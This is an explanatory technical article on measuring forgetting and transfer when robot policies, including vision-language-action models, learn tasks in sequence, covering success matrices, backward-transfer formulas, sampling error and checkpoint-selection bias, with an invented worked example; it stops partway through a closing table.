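# Measuring forgetting and transfer in sequential reinforcement learning

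## Forgetting and transfer when tasks are learned one after another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the software that controls a robot arm, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting position until the agent succeeds or runs out of time. In many robot tasks the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the natural score is the success rate, the share of episodes that end in success.

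Continual reinforcement learning extends this to a series of tasks that arrive one after another. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a strict form in which the agent does not control the order of the tasks. While it trains on the fifth task, it cannot return to the environments of the first four or use data from them, but the aim is a single policy that performs well on average across all five. These restrictions apply only to training; an evaluator must still be able to run the old tasks, because that is the only way to measure how well the policy now performs on them.

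It is debatable whether an agent should stay good at every task it has learned. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who learned tennis when young, has not practised since, and now plays badly. An evaluator who finds this kind of forgetting acceptable should decide before the run which old tasks matter, because a plain average counts them all equally.

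### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem is older than modern reinforcement learning. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. Robert French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) reports that within one to five learning trials on the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. They fell to 1% after five more trials and to zero by the fifteenth trial. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually. The abrupt kind is called catastrophic forgetting, though researchers now use the term for almost any large drop in performance on old tasks.

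A network forgets because it stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, which is also why it can generalise from one case to another. Training on a new task changes the weights to suit that task, and nothing in the procedure checks whether they still suit the old ones. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a small change to the weights wrecks earlier learning.

Early researchers also found that the size of the loss depends on the test. A network that got every old item wrong could often relearn the items very quickly, so some trace of them had survived. A success rate measures what the policy can do now, but not how much training it would need to recover a lost skill.

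### Stability and plasticity

Stability is the ability to keep old skills while learning new ones, and plasticity is the ability to learn new ones. A network with frozen weights would be perfectly stable but have no plasticity. Sequential fine-tuning is at the other end, training on each task in turn with no mechanism to prevent forgetting. Studies commonly use it as the baseline to beat. The usual upper reference point is a multi-task policy, which is deliberately trained on all the tasks at once instead of one after another.

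In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran both on a physical robot arm, with a large pretrained model and five household tasks. They used human demonstrations instead of trial and error, so this is supervised learning, but the trade-off is the same. The table shows scores after the fifth task, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives credit for partial completion.

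| Task, in training order | Trained alone | Sequential fine-tuning | Sequential with replay | All tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Hang cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Press button | 100 | 20 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Fold towel | 52 | 32 | 96 | 92 |
| Push box | 85 | 85 | 95 | 95 |

Under sequential fine-tuning, the robot showed excellent plasticity but forgot earlier tasks. Its average score on the first four tasks was 99 just after it had trained on each of them, and 18 at the end. Replay, which mixes stored demonstrations of old tasks into the new training, reduced or eliminated this forgetting, depending on how much was used. When 5% of training batches came from old tasks, earlier scores still fell by 21 points on average. At 20% they rose slightly. At 50% they rose by almost nine points, but the robot learned the new tasks less well. The configuration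 lists a single training seed (the random starting state of a run), so small differences between the columns mean little, but the drop from 99 to 18 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Replay is one of three families of remedies:

- Regularisation methods add a penalty for changing weights, usually a heavier one for the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks.
- Replay methods keep some data from earlier tasks, or the old policy's outputs on them, and train on these alongside the new task.
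- Parameter-isolation methods give each task weights of its own, which later training cannot touch.

Methods that reduce forgetting all have drawbacks, and they often reduce plasticity. In *Continual World*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot arm on a sequence of ten tasks, then repeated the sequence. Sequential fine-tuning ended with an average success rate of 0.05, after losing an average of 0.73 per task to forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known regularisation method, lost only 0.02 per task and finished at 0.60, but the agent learned its tasks more slowly than it would have from scratch. PackNet, which isolates parameters, reached 0.80 with no measurable forgetting, but it must be given the number of tasks in advance and the identity of the current task at test time.

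In the same experiment, the multi-task reference scored 0.51, or 0.65 after the researchers evened out reward scales across tasks, both below PackNet's score. On Zhu and colleagues' robot, training on everything at once also did worse than replay, mostly because of the button. It is better to treat the multi-task reference as another policy with its own training problems, although papers often call it an upper bound or an "oracle". A method that beats it has not necessarily done anything remarkable.

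### What reinforcement learning adds to the measurement problem

Forgetting and transfer are harder to measure in reinforcement learning than in image classification because the agent's actions affect the data it trains on, and its score can vary between evaluations even when the network hasn't changed. An image classifier's training examples don't depend on its outputs, and once trained, it normally gets the same score each time it is tested on the same images.

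The agent gathers its own data, so what it practises depends on what it can already do. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) took a simulated robot that could pick up and place objects but could not open drawers, and trained it on a task that required opening a drawer and then moving an object. Early in training the robot never got past the drawer, so it didn't practise picking and placing, and that skill decayed before the robot reached the part of the task that needed it. A failed episode may therefore mean that the robot has lost a skill or that it never reached the stage where the skill applies. Scoring each stage separately helps to distinguish the two.

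How an agent explores, or tries actions whose results it does not yet know, also affects the scores. In *Continual World*, training on a task sometimes helped surprisingly little when the agent met the same task again. Wołczyk and colleagues found that this happened because they emptied the store of past experience at each change of task. The algorithm then refilled it with random actions, which hurt a policy that had been competent. Keeping the old experience improved the result, and so did exploring with the current policy. A measured lack of transfer can therefore come from the exploration routine, even when the network's knowledge is largely intact.

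Scores are also noisy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) attribute the noise to chance in the task, exploratory choices, random initial weights and even the hardware. Researchers usually train three to ten times per task because more runs would take too much compute. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues found that estimating the median score reliably took closer to 50 to 100 runs.

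Evaluating even one trained policy takes many episodes. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials per policy at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. Evaluators want to detect a ten-point drop on an old task, but 20 or 50 episodes before and after later training will often be too few. Some robot policies also draw random numbers to produce each action. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that for such policies, repeated tests on identical scenes still differed by 2 to 3% after the number of trials was increased. Running more episodes improves the estimate for one trained policy, but accounting for differences between training runs requires more seeds.

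### Policies that start with skills

Until recently, most of this research used small networks that began with random weights. Such a network can do almost nothing at first, so it can only lose what the sequence has taught it. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, by contrast, is a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produces robot actions. Developers typically start with a model trained on internet images and text, then train it further on large collections of robot demonstrations. The resulting model can often perform tasks it wasn't specifically trained on.

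The evaluator has to test a policy of this kind before it trains on the first task as well as after. The base policy, which is the policy before the sequence starts, may already succeed half the time, in which case a final score of 60% is a gain of only 10 percentage points. The policy also has more abilities to lose, including some that the training sequence doesn't cover.

Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a VLA model with seven billion parameters on five simulated tasks, one after another, and held out five similar tasks. They updated the model through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. With plain sequential fine-tuning, success rose from 56.9% to 81.2% of episodes on the training tasks and from 51.5% to 57.1% on the held-out tasks, with average forgetting of 0.3 points. With EWC, average forgetting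 was about as low, but success on the training tasks reached only 66.1%.

Hu and colleagues then changed one component at a time. When they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised learning from demonstrations, average forgetting was 78.7 points and held-out success fell to 1.1%. When they kept reinforcement learning but trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, held-out success fell to zero. They explain the first result by arguing that reinforcement learning only shifts probability among actions the policy already tries, so the policy drifts slowly, whereas demonstrations can move it towards actions it would almost never have taken.

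Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, used only supervised learning, and their models resisted forgetting only with replay. Without replay, two VLA models lost about 70 and 75 points on a suite of object-handling tasks; with it, they lost almost nothing. They also repeated the old relearning test, which measures how quickly a model regains its performance on an earlier task, using models that had forgotten heavily after training with a very small replay store. The results suggest that much of the skill that seemed lost, judging by success rates, could be recovered quickly in a pretrained model. One of the VLA models regained its best score on an old task in 6 to 11% of the original training time, whereas a small network without pretraining took longer than it had the first time on three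 of four suites.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that simulated benchmarks understate how much these models forget, because the tasks resemble one another and may have been in the pretraining data. This is a fair objection to any low forgetting figure from simulation. But their own robot learned from demonstrations, and Hu and colleagues also saw collapse when models learned that way, so it remains unclear whether models trained with reinforcement learning would forget as little on physical hardware as in simulation.

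An evaluator of a sequential run needs to measure four things. Final average success measures what the agent can do at the end. Backward transfer measures how later training changes performance on tasks already learned, which is usually a loss but occasionally a gain. Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks helped with later ones, though researchers use two quite different definitions of it. Measuring what happened to abilities that were never trained in the sequence requires tasks kept out of training altogether. The first three measurements start from one table of success rates, called the success matrix, which must include a row for the policy before any training.

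## Running the evaluation and filling in the success matrix

The success matrix comes from image classification. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) noted that most work on sequences of tasks reported only average performance across all tasks, which can't show whether later training helped or damaged performance on earlier ones. The paper proposed testing the network on every task after each stage of training and recording the results in a table with one row per stage and one column per task. It also tested the randomly initialized network before any training, as a baseline for forward transfer.

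Each entry S_{i,j} in the success matrix is the success rate on task j after training on the i-th task, and S_{0,j} is the base policy's success rate on task j.

### The procedure

1. Choose the training tasks and the held-out tasks. If the model needs preparation, such as a short round of supervised training so that it sometimes succeeds, finish that first. The base policy is the policy after this preparation.
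2. Fix the order of the training tasks and write it down.
3. Fix the test settings: episodes per task, starting positions, time limit, and how the policy picks its actions.
4. Test the base policy on every training task and every held-out task. These results are row 0.
5. Train on the first task for a set number of episodes and save the weights.
6. Test the saved policy on every task, including those it has not trained on yet, and record a new row. Keep the test episodes out of the training data.
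7. Continue from the same weights on the next task, and repeat steps 5 and 6 until the last task is done.
8. Run the whole sequence again with other seeds.

Evaluators often run only part of step 6. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setting as testing the agent on all previously learned tasks after it learns each new one. This is enough to measure forgetting, but measuring forward transfer also requires tests on future tasks. An evaluator who saved the weights at every stage can still run those tests later.

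Step 3 matters because any change of settings between rows looks like an effect of training. The settings differ in this way in the results published with the models of RLinf, the open-source training framework on which Hu and colleagues built their experiments. Supervised models are tested by always taking the most probable action, while models trained by reinforcement learning are tested by sampling actions and averaging two passes. This is defensible when the goal is to test each model the way it was trained to run. In a success matrix, though, the base policy is often a supervised model and every later row comes from reinforcement learning, so using these settings would mix the effect of training with the effect of sampling.

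Time limits can cause similar problems. LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of robot manipulation tasks, grouped into suites. RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation* includes example settings that give one model 240 steps per episode on the LIBERO-Spatial suite and another model 480. A slow policy could fail with 240 steps but succeed with 480.

### A worked matrix

In the following invented example, the policy trains on four tasks in the order A, B, C, D. The last column is the mean over several held-out tasks. All figures are percentages, and bold marks the result on each task just after the policy trained on it.

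| Tested | A | B | C | D | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 (base policy) | 40 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| After A | **80** | 56 | 30 | 58 | 48 |
| After B | 74 | **90** | 42 | 60 | 50 |
| After C | 84 | 80 | **70** | 66 | 47 |
| After D | 70 | 84 | 64 | **92** | 49 |

The table is easiest to read one column at a time. The policy succeeded on task A in 40% of episodes at the start and in 80% after training on it. Success then fell to 74%, rose to 84% and ended at 70%. All entries below the bold diagonal show how later training affected a task the policy had already learned, with forgetting where success falls and improvement where it rises.

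The entries above the diagonal, together with row 0, show forward transfer. The success rate on task C was 30% for the base policy, 30% after training on A, and 42% after training on B, all before the policy trained on C. For forward transfer, column A has only its baseline, because the policy trained on A first. Column D has nothing below the diagonal, because the policy trained on D last. The held-out column has no diagonal entry, because the policy never trains on those tasks.

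Some of these tests are optional if time is short. Final success needs the last row, backward transfer also needs the diagonal, and forward transfer needs row 0 and the test on each task just before its own training. That leaves six entries among the training tasks that none of the usual averages use: 30 and 58 after A, 74 and 60 after B, and 84 and 80 after C. These entries help show when a change happened. The diagonal and the last row alone would show that task A lost 10 points, but not when. The middle rows suggest that the loss came during training on D, since A was at 84% just before.

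### The design of a real study

Hu and colleagues used this matrix with three VLA models on simulated robot tasks. They first gave each model some supervised training on demonstrations from the benchmark, so that reinforcement learning began with a policy that already succeeded part of the time.

| Benchmark | Model | Demonstrations in preparation | Base success on training tasks | Training tasks | Training episodes per task |
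|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | OpenVLA-OFT | 10 | 55.6% | 5 | 10,240 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | OpenVLA-OFT | 10 | 56.9% | 5 | 10,240 |
| LIBERO-Long | OpenVLA-OFT | 432 | 83.0% | 5 | 5,120 |
| RoboCasa | Pi-0 | 240 | 18.9% | 4 | 3,840 |
| ManiSkill | OpenVLA | 140 | 51.6% | 4 | 10,240 |

The tasks within a LIBERO suite are similar. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate, and only the bowl's starting position differs. In LIBERO-Object, it puts a different grocery item in a basket in each task. LIBERO-Long has multi-step tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing the drawer. Each suite has ten tasks, five for training and five held out, so one run fills a table of six rows and ten columns.

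Hu and colleagues ran three seeds for each experiment and reported the mean and its standard error. The whole study took about 3,600 GPU-days on Nvidia A100 chips, so they looked for trends that recur across benchmarks and did not claim statistical significance for single comparisons.

They chose training tasks on which the base policy's success rate was neither near zero nor close to 100%, so that the policy would have something to refine and enough room to improve. Such tasks also suit the learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares a group of attempts, eight in this study, and favours the actions from attempts that scored above the group's average. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, there is no difference to learn from. At a success rate of 2%, about 85% of groups would consist entirely of failures, and at 98% the same share would consist entirely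 of successes. At 57%, only about one group in eighty would be uninformative.

The choice affects every number in the matrix. Forward transfer can be positive or negative for a task that starts at 57%, but it can't be negative for one that starts at zero. The choice also changes the scale of forgetting. If a policy improves from 57% to 81% on a task and then loses everything the sequence taught it, success falls by 24 points. A larger fall would mean that the policy had also lost ability it had before the sequence. A policy that had risen from zero to 81% would fall by 81 points if it lost everything it had learned. The results describe how well a policy keeps skills it already partly had, and are weaker evidence about skills it has to learn from nothing.

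In LIBERO, the rule also determines the held-out set, which consists of the suite's remaining tasks. On LIBERO-Object, the base policy succeeded in 55.6% of episodes on the training tasks and 19.6% on the held-out tasks, so the held-out tasks were already harder for the policy before sequential training.

An evaluator who selects tasks by the base policy's success rate should test that policy again, on new episodes, once the tasks are settled. Suppose the evaluator accepts only tasks on which the policy scores above 20% in a trial of 50 episodes. Some tasks with a true success rate of 15% will pass by luck. Entering their lucky scores in row 0 makes later improvement look too small.

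### Test episodes and sampling error

A success rate measured over 50 episodes is an estimate of the policy's true success rate. If the true rate is p, the standard error over n independent episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is roughly how far the measured rate typically falls from the true one. For a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, 50 episodes give a standard error of √(0.16/50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

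Forgetting is the difference between two such estimates, so its error is √2 × 5.7 = 8.0 points. In a sequence of five tasks, negative backward transfer (NBT) averages this difference over the four earlier tasks, which divides the error by √4, to about 4.0 points. The table gives the same quantities for larger tests, in percentage points and at 80% success.

| Episodes per test | One success rate | Forgetting on one task | NBT over four earlier tasks |
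|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either side of the estimate. With 50 episodes per test, a measured NBT of 5 points is therefore compatible with anything from no forgetting to 13 points of it. In the worked matrix, the success rate on Task A fell from 80% to 70%. If each figure came from 50 separate episodes, the standard error of that fall is 8.6 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

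Reusing the same starting positions in every row usually reduces the standard error of a change in success rate, as long as the evaluator compares results position by position. Suppose the policy succeeds on task A from 40 of 50 positions after training on it and from 35 of the same 50 at the end. If it lost six positions and gained one, the standard error of the 10-point fall is about 5.1 points, compared with 8.6 without pairing. If it lost 15 and gained 10, the standard error is about 9.9 points, so pairing has not helped. The evaluator needs to save the result of each episode, not just the totals, to tell these cases apart.

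If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, running the same 50 fixed positions again produces the same 50 results, so the extra pass adds no information about how the policy would do from other positions.

Hu and colleagues do not report how many test episodes they used to calculate their success rates. LIBERO supplies about 50 fixed starting states per task, and RLinf's guidance is to run at least one episode from each, but the published success rates do not fit a single pass through those states. Five tasks with 50 episodes each make 250 episodes, so every average would be a multiple of 0.4 points, and the base policy's 56.9% on LIBERO-Spatial is not. The error bars also suggest larger tests. With three seeds and 50 independent episodes per test, sampling error alone would give NBT a standard error of roughly 2 points. The published standard errors for the LIBERO suites average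 about 1.1, excluding the method that isolates parameters and so cannot forget. Shared starting states could explain part of that gap. Anyone reproducing the study should take the episode count from the released code and not assume 50.

Running more test episodes is practical in simulation. At 50 episodes per test, a matrix with six rows and ten columns takes 3,000 episodes, compared with 51,200 for training on five LIBERO-Spatial tasks. At 200 per test it takes 12,000, still less than a quarter of the training episodes. On a physical robot, filling the same matrix may be impractical, and it would be better to test fewer tasks with enough episodes each than to fill every entry with ten episodes.

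### Variation between seeds

The variance of measured NBT is the sum of the variance between seeds and the variance from sampling error. Suppose true NBT has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 4 points, as with 50 episodes per test. Measured NBT then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the mean of three seeds has a standard error of 2.9. Using 200 episodes per test reduces the standard error to 2.1. With no sampling error it would still be 1.7, so reducing it further would require more seeds.

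A standard error estimated from only three seeds is itself unreliable, so a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, rather than the usual two. If a result is printed as 0.3 ± 0.5, where 0.5 is the standard error, the interval is about 2.2 points either side. The spread between seeds already includes sampling error from the later rows, so adding that error separately would count it twice.

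Averaging over seeds does not remove measurement error in row 0, because every seed normally starts from the same base policy. If that policy's measured success is 3 points too high by chance, every run inherits the same error. Hu and colleagues tested a parameter-isolation method that switches each task's add-on weights off for all other tasks. The method therefore behaves exactly like the base policy on held-out tasks, and they report its held-out success on LIBERO-Spatial as 51.5 ± 0.0. The seeds have to agree here, so the zero is not evidence that the 51.5 is accurate. An error in row 0 shifts all methods equally and so does not affect comparisons between them, but it does bias estimates of improvement over the base policy. This is a good reason to give row 0 several times as many episodes as the other rows.

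### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training. Researchers often save several while training on a task, test them all and keep the best. In a sequential evaluation, this makes the agent appear to have forgotten more than it has.

If five checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and each is tested with 50 episodes, their scores will scatter around 80% with a standard error of 5.7 points. The highest of the five will be on average about 1.16 standard errors above the true rate, so an evaluator who records the highest score will enter roughly 86.6% in the matrix. If the policy's ability hasn't changed by the end of the sequence, testing it again without selecting the best of several checkpoints will give about 80% on average, and the matrix will show a false loss of 6.6 points. With ten checkpoints, the false loss is about 8.7 points.

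Averaging over tasks or seeds doesn't remove this bias, because the selection raises every diagonal entry. NBT over four earlier tasks will still be 6.6 points too high, however many seeds are used. Choosing the final checkpoint by its score inflates the last row, which lowers NBT and hides real forgetting.

The simplest protection is to fix the training budget beforehand and always use the last checkpoint. If training is unstable and selection is unavoidable, the evaluator can choose a checkpoint with one set of episodes and fill in the matrix with another. The second set should use different starting positions, because a policy that scored well by chance may do so again from the same ones. Training on the next task must also continue from the chosen checkpoint, so that the rows below the diagonal entry evaluate policies trained from the one measured on the diagonal.

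Some definitions of forgetting introduce the same bias even when nobody chooses a checkpoint. Pan and colleagues note that benchmarks measure the loss from different reference points, including the best score so far and results from intermediate checkpoints. In the worked matrix, task A's loss is 14 points from its best score of 84%, but 10 points from its score just after training. Testing more often tends to raise the best score by chance alone.

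Choosing between settings works the same way. Hu and colleagues tried several values for the settings specific to methods such as elastic weight consolidation and kept the best, but did not tune sequential fine-tuning. Any resulting bias would favour the competing methods, which makes sequential fine-tuning's good results more credible.

### When to test

A matrix with one row per task shows how well the policy performs only at the end of each stage. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested image classifiers after every training step and found that accuracy on old tasks fell sharply when a new task began, then partly recovered. They call this temporary loss the stability gap. It appeared even with methods meant to prevent forgetting, including replay and regularisation, and was larger when consecutive tasks were less alike.

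De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on 20 groups of image classes in turn. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%. They also recorded the lowest accuracy on each earlier task at any time after the network learned it. These minimums averaged 0.5% when they tested after every step and 3.6% when they tested every 1,000 steps, so fairly infrequent testing was enough to reveal most of the drop. The 32.9% is not strictly comparable with these averages because it includes the task just learned, but the network had at some point lost nearly all its ability on typical earlier tasks.

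Hu and colleagues define their matrix by tests at the end of each task, so their low forgetting figures don't show whether skills dipped and recovered during training. A temporary dip is harmless if the robot trains offline and returns to work only when a stage is finished, but it may be the most dangerous part of the sequence if the robot keeps working while it learns.

Testing a robot policy after every update would take too long. A practical compromise is to test the old tasks after the first few updates on a new task, then at a tenth and a quarter of the training budget, because scores on the old tasks drop early. The lowest score in such a series may reflect sampling error rather than forgetting. De Lange and colleagues used 1,000 test images per task, which keeps this error small. With 50 episodes per test, the lowest of ten scores will average about 71% even if the policy's true success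 rate stays at 80%. It is worth retesting the saved checkpoint with new episodes before reporting a dip.

More frequent testing also helps when the boundaries between tasks are blurred. For instance, if a warehouse robot handles a slowly changing mix of objects, there is no clear point at which to test "after task B". The evaluator can instead add a row to the matrix every fixed number of training episodes and record what share of recent training came from each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato allowed for a matrix with more rows than tasks, and plotting one of its columns gives a learning curve.

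Forgetting then needs a reference point that doesn't depend on a boundary. De Lange and colleagues propose windowed forgetting, which takes each task's largest fall from an earlier score to a later one within any window of consecutive tests, then averages these falls over tasks. With a window of two tests, the worked matrix gives falls of 14, 10, 6 and 2 points for tasks A to D, an average of 8. Task D's 2-point fall happened before the policy trained on it, so the measure mixes the loss of learned skills with the loss of ability the base policy already had. Noisy tests also inflate the measure, because it uses the largest falls.

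Alternatively, the evaluator can decide beforehand that a task's training has ended when its share of recent episodes drops below, say, 5%, and use the next row as the reference. Tasks that return later need a similar rule, because Hu and colleagues' definition of forgetting assumes that each task has only one period of training. The evaluator can keep a single column for a returning task and measure each loss from the end of the most recent period of training until training resumes.

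## Computing final success and backward transfer

Final average success (AVG) is the mean of the last row of the success matrix, counting only the training tasks. For a sequence of T tasks,

AVG = (1/T) Σ S_{T,j}, summed over j = 1 to T.

In the worked matrix, the last row is 70, 84, 64 and 92, so AVG is 310/4 = 77.5%. The base policy averaged 45% on the same four tasks, so training on the full sequence raised average success by 32.5 points.

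Evaluators should report AVG with its change from row 0, as Hu and colleagues do. In their study, sequential fine-tuning raised AVG from 83.0% to 89.8% on LIBERO-Long, a gain of 6.8 points. On RoboCasa, AVG reached only 29.5%, but the gain was larger, at 10.6 points. An average also hides the spread between tasks, which runs from 64% to 92% in the worked matrix. Most sequences are short enough for the evaluator to print the whole last row.

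Papers that plot an average after every stage don't all average over the same tasks. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) counts only the tasks trained so far, while Wołczyk and colleagues count every task in the sequence from the start. The two curves look quite different for the worked matrix:

| Average over | After A | After B | After C | After D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
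| Tasks trained so far | 80.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 | 77.5 |
| All four tasks | 56.0 | 66.5 | 75.0 | 77.5 |

The average in the top row falls after B because it then includes task C, at 70%. Tasks A and B together averaged 82% both before and after training on C, so the drop does not show that the policy got worse.

Díaz-Rodríguez, Lomonaco and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, average every entry on and below the diagonal to score the policy's whole history, not just its end. They call the result accuracy, which is 78.8% here, and a reader could easily mistake it for AVG.

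### Learned success and NBT

Negative backward transfer compares each task's final score with its score just after training:

NBT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (S_{j,j} − S_{T,j}), summed over j = 1 to T − 1.

Tasks A, B and C lost 10, 6 and 6 points, so NBT is 22/3, or 7.3 points. The sum leaves out D, the last task. Hu and colleagues use this formula, which is Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's backward transfer with the sign reversed. Backward transfer for the same run is −7.3 points, so comparing results across papers requires checking which sign each one uses.

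Learned success is the mean of the diagonal, (80 + 90 + 70 + 92)/4 = 83.0%. It measures how well the policy did on each task just after training on it. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) calls this metric forward transfer, while *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) uses that term for success averaged over the checkpoints saved while the policy trains on a task. Both metrics lack a comparison with a policy that skipped the earlier tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of transfer.

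A simple identity links AVG, learned success and NBT. The last task's loss is S_{T,T} − S_{T,T} = 0, so adding it to the sum in NBT changes nothing. The sum of losses over all T tasks therefore equals (T − 1) × NBT, and it also equals T × (learned success − AVG). Dividing by T gives

AVG = learned success − ((T − 1)/T) × NBT.

For the worked matrix, this gives 83.0 − (3/4) × 7.33 = 83.0 − 5.5 = 77.5, which matches the direct calculation. If the three numbers in a published table don't satisfy this equation to within rounding error, the paper uses a different formula for at least one of them.

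The identity can also be used to calculate learned success when a paper reports AVG and NBT but omits it, as Hu and colleagues do. When they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised learning on five LIBERO-Spatial tasks, AVG was 29.9% and NBT was 78.7 points. Learned success was therefore 29.9 + 0.8 × 78.7 = 92.9%, compared with 81.4% for reinforcement learning. The supervised policy did better on average just after training on each task, but then lost most of that ability.

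The label "average success rate" is also ambiguous. For sequential fine-tuning of Pi0, a VLA model, on the ten LIBERO-Object tasks, Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 91.0% and an NBT of 69.6 points. The 91.0% makes sense as learned success but can hardly be AVG, because a policy that lost about 70 points per task would not finish at 91%. If the average loss at the end of the sequence was close to the reported NBT, AVG was 91.0 − 0.9 × 69.6, or roughly 28%.

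### Other formulas for forgetting

Researchers use the word "forgetting" for several other averages of the same matrix. Wołczyk and colleagues average the losses over all the tasks, including the last, whose loss is zero by definition. On the worked matrix that gives 22/4 = 5.5 points. This definition is convenient because AVG then equals learned success minus forgetting. The average is a quarter smaller than NBT for four tasks but only 5% smaller for 20, so the choice matters most for short sequences.

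*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) measures forgetting as the drop from a task's best earlier score. This makes task A's drop 14 points instead of 10. Tasks B and C scored best just after training, so their drops are still 6 points each, and the average is (14 + 6 + 6)/3 = 8.7.

Chaudhry and colleagues defend measuring forgetting from the best score with the example of an image classifier whose accuracy on its first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages. Its forgetting is 0.3 when measured from the best score, but 0.2 when measured from the score just after training, which ignores the improvement to 0.8. The drawback is that a classifier with scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would get the better forgetting score, 0.2, although it starts and ends at the same accuracy as the first classifier and is never more accurate. The fall from the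 best score is the right measure of how far a policy has dropped below ability it once showed, but a poor measure of whether later training did harm overall.

As *Memory Anchors* restates it, the version associated with the LIBERO benchmark averages each task's loss over every later stage, then averages those means across tasks. Task A scored 80% just after training and 74%, 84% and 70% later, so its losses are 6, −4 and 10 points, with a mean of 4. The mean losses for tasks B and C are 8 and 6, so the average across the three tasks is 6.0.

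Liu and colleagues print the same formula for each task but divide the total by the number of all tasks. That number includes the last task, for which the formula would require dividing by zero. Counting the last task as zero gives 18/4 = 4.5 for the worked matrix, but their published numbers suggest that they left it out. On LIBERO-Spatial, with the smallest replay store, a small diffusion-based policy has an average success rate of 75.3% and an NBT of 77.9 points. If the 75.3% is learned success, NBT could not exceed it with the last task counted as zero.

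Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues instead weight every entry below the diagonal equally. The six losses in the worked matrix total 34 points, an average of 5.7. Task A supplies three of the six entries and task C only one, so earlier tasks count more. *Continual Policy Consolidation* reports backward transfer separately after each stage, which gives −6.0 after B, −3.0 after C and −7.3 after D. The last value is NBT with the sign reversed.

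#### Isolated forgetting

None of these averages identifies which later task caused a loss. Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *CORA*, a set of benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning, originally measured the fall from the best earlier score. In a revised version of *CORA*, they replaced this with isolated forgetting, which compares the score on an old task immediately before and after training on one later task. They wanted to separate the effect of that task from the effects of everything before it. On the worked matrix, in percentage points, with negative numbers for improvements:

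| Old task | Training on B | Training on C | Training on D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −10 | 14 | 10 |
| B | – | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| C | – | – | 6 | 6 |

Each row sums to the loss that NBT uses. Success on A fell most during training on D, while training on C raised success on A by as much as it lowered success on B. The six entries average 3.7 points.

Powers and colleagues also divide each difference by the highest score the agent reached on the old task during the run, because their video games have very different reward scales. They then multiply the results by ten to make their tables easier to read. Success rates already share a scale, so an evaluator using them can skip the division. The paper describes its summary number as an average, but the printed formula is a sum. For IMPALA, an algorithm without protection against forgetting, the summary score on six Atari games is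 2.3. If that is an average over the 15 pairs of games, the agent lost an average of about 69% of its peak score on the five earlier games. If it is a sum, the loss was only about 5%. The original version of the paper describes Atari as particularly prone to forgetting, so the average is much more likely.

The two versions of *CORA* show how much a forgetting score depends on the details of its calculation. IMPALA's score on Atari was 5.6 in the original and 2.3 in the revision. On Procgen, another set of video games, EWC had the highest forgetting of five methods in the original, at 2.5. In the revision it scored 0.7, below IMPALA's 1.2. The revision changed the formula, but it also counted only one pass through the task sequence and used 20 seeds on Procgen instead of five.

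#### Choosing a formula

| Measure | Worked matrix | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| NBT, from the last row | 7.3 | How much success on earlier tasks has the policy lost by the end? |
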